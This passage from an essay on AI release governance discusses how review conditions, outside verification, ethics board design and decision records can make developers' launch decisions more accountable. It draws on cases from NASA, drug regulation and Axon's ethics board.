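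Members of the NASA team assessing the damage to Columbia told investigators that they hadn't spoken up more because they feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. Safety staff attended the meetings but asked few questions, and the most senior of them deferred to the programme's managers. NASA therefore heard too few concerns, even though it employed people to raise them. In the English intensive-care unit that transformed its practice, by contrast, junior staff knew that a senior doctor would support them.

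These are case studies, so they show how fear can silence people but not how much formal protection would help. Companies can forbid retaliation more easily than they can prevent it, because a manager who can't dismiss an engineer for objecting can still leave them off the next interesting project. Anonymous reporting helps less in a team of five, where everyone can guess who complained. Protection also does little if management never acts on concerns, because staff will soon stop raising them.

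### Checking that conditions stick

Reviewers often approve a launch on condition that the company does something later, when they have less influence over it.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty when they approve a drug early and ask the manufacturer for more studies. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* examined such requirements after about seven years. In Europe, manufacturers had met all of them for half of the approvals, and on time for only one approval. Every unfinished requirement was behind schedule. In the United States, manufacturers had completed or been excused from the requirements for 13 of 17 approvals, though eight of those were late.

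Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company kept its commitments. In *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019) looked at 27 new trials that manufacturers had agreed to run and whose progress the FDA had to report publicly. The agency's files had no up-to-date status for 12 of them. Some of the companies may still have done the work, since nearly all the finished, publicly registered trials in the wider study had reported results on the register.

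These figures show that companies often fall behind on their promises, but not whether a remedy such as public tracking would help. In its appendix on the Oversight Board for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term. Outsiders can follow such a list and ask why an item hasn't progressed, but the company decides what counts as complete.

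A stronger remedy is an approval that expires. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest this for AI agents, which would stop on a set date unless somebody renewed them. If Larch's developer promised a better filter within three months, the release committee could approve the launch for only three months. The company would then need a new decision to keep selling the model without the filter. The expiry date would not help if renewal became automatic, which is a real danger once hospitals depend on the model.

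### Outside verification

An outsider can improve a review without the power to block anything. In Gujarat, auditors knew somebody might recheck any of their readings. An AI developer could let an outside team repeat an unannounced random sample of its safety tests.

So far, outsiders have mostly checked developers' arguments. Their criticism can change a document. For example, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report in response to criticism (METR, 2026), which would count as changed wording on the outcome scale.

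Outsiders who see only published documents can check even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for having clear rules on how it makes go/no-go decisions, but a company can score well for clarity even if its leaders overrule every recommendation.

Reviewers who depend on the developer for information will struggle to catch a developer that wants to mislead them. If the developer can choose whom to invite back, reviewers also have a reason to soften their criticism. A legal right of access would help with both problems, though someone would have to decide which secrets reviewers may see.

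### Designing an ethics board

A company could combine several of these features in an ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices.

| Choice | Main options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, check risk management, interpret ethics principles, hear from whistleblowers | A board that only discusses principles may never see a launch |
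| Legal structure | A separate organisation under contract, or a group of employees | Outsiders are more independent, while employees find information more easily |
| Members | Few or many, full-time or part-time, chosen by the company or by the board | The company can steer a board whose members it appoints |
| Decisions | Advice or binding votes | Management can go ahead despite advice |
| Resources | Money, information and outside experts | Whoever controls the budget has influence over the board |

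The choices depend on each other. A board that meets twice a year can't review every launch properly, so giving it a veto would force it to delay launches or approve them without much thought. A contract may also be less binding than it seems, because a company that breaks it may only have to pay compensation. Rights attached to shares are harder to ignore. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose directors, but this gives it only indirect influence over a particular release.

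Members of an advisory board can resign in protest. Nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the plan but effectively ended the board, so members can protest this way only once.

Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to do it. Management might then act on more problems while staff find fewer. The researchers suggest that the company tell these teams clearly what it still expects of them and give them incentives to do it.

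For dangerous models, the evidence above favours a small full-time board with independent funding and a veto limited to severe risks. The board could advise on everything else. Few companies would agree to this voluntarily, because the board would take power from the people who would have to set it up.

### Records that block nothing

The weakest kind of review only produces a document, but that document can still affect later decisions. Suppose somebody had recorded why Larch's reviewers wanted two more weeks to test the filter, and that the chief executive refused. If users later got around the filter, reviewers of the next model could cite the record when asking for more time. A regulator could demand to see it, and an injured person's lawyer might use it in court. A chief executive who expects this may think harder before refusing.

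European guidance already asks companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a model, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A record that also includes the objections is more useful, since a company can write a persuasive case for almost any launch.

The threat of a lawsuit could also make records worse, because staff who expect a hostile lawyer to read their words may write nothing down or ask the company's lawyers to soften what they write. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving the full record to an independent supervisor and publishing only a summary, without the names of those who objected. They also propose judging a decision by what people knew at the time. Otherwise managers might avoid every risky project, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

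Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write the review record before the decision is made. A record written afterward can show that somebody objected, but not that the objection could have changed the decision. They also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. They consider this more informative than the number of launches stopped, because a launch doesn't need to be stopped if the team fixes the problem when a reviewer raises it.
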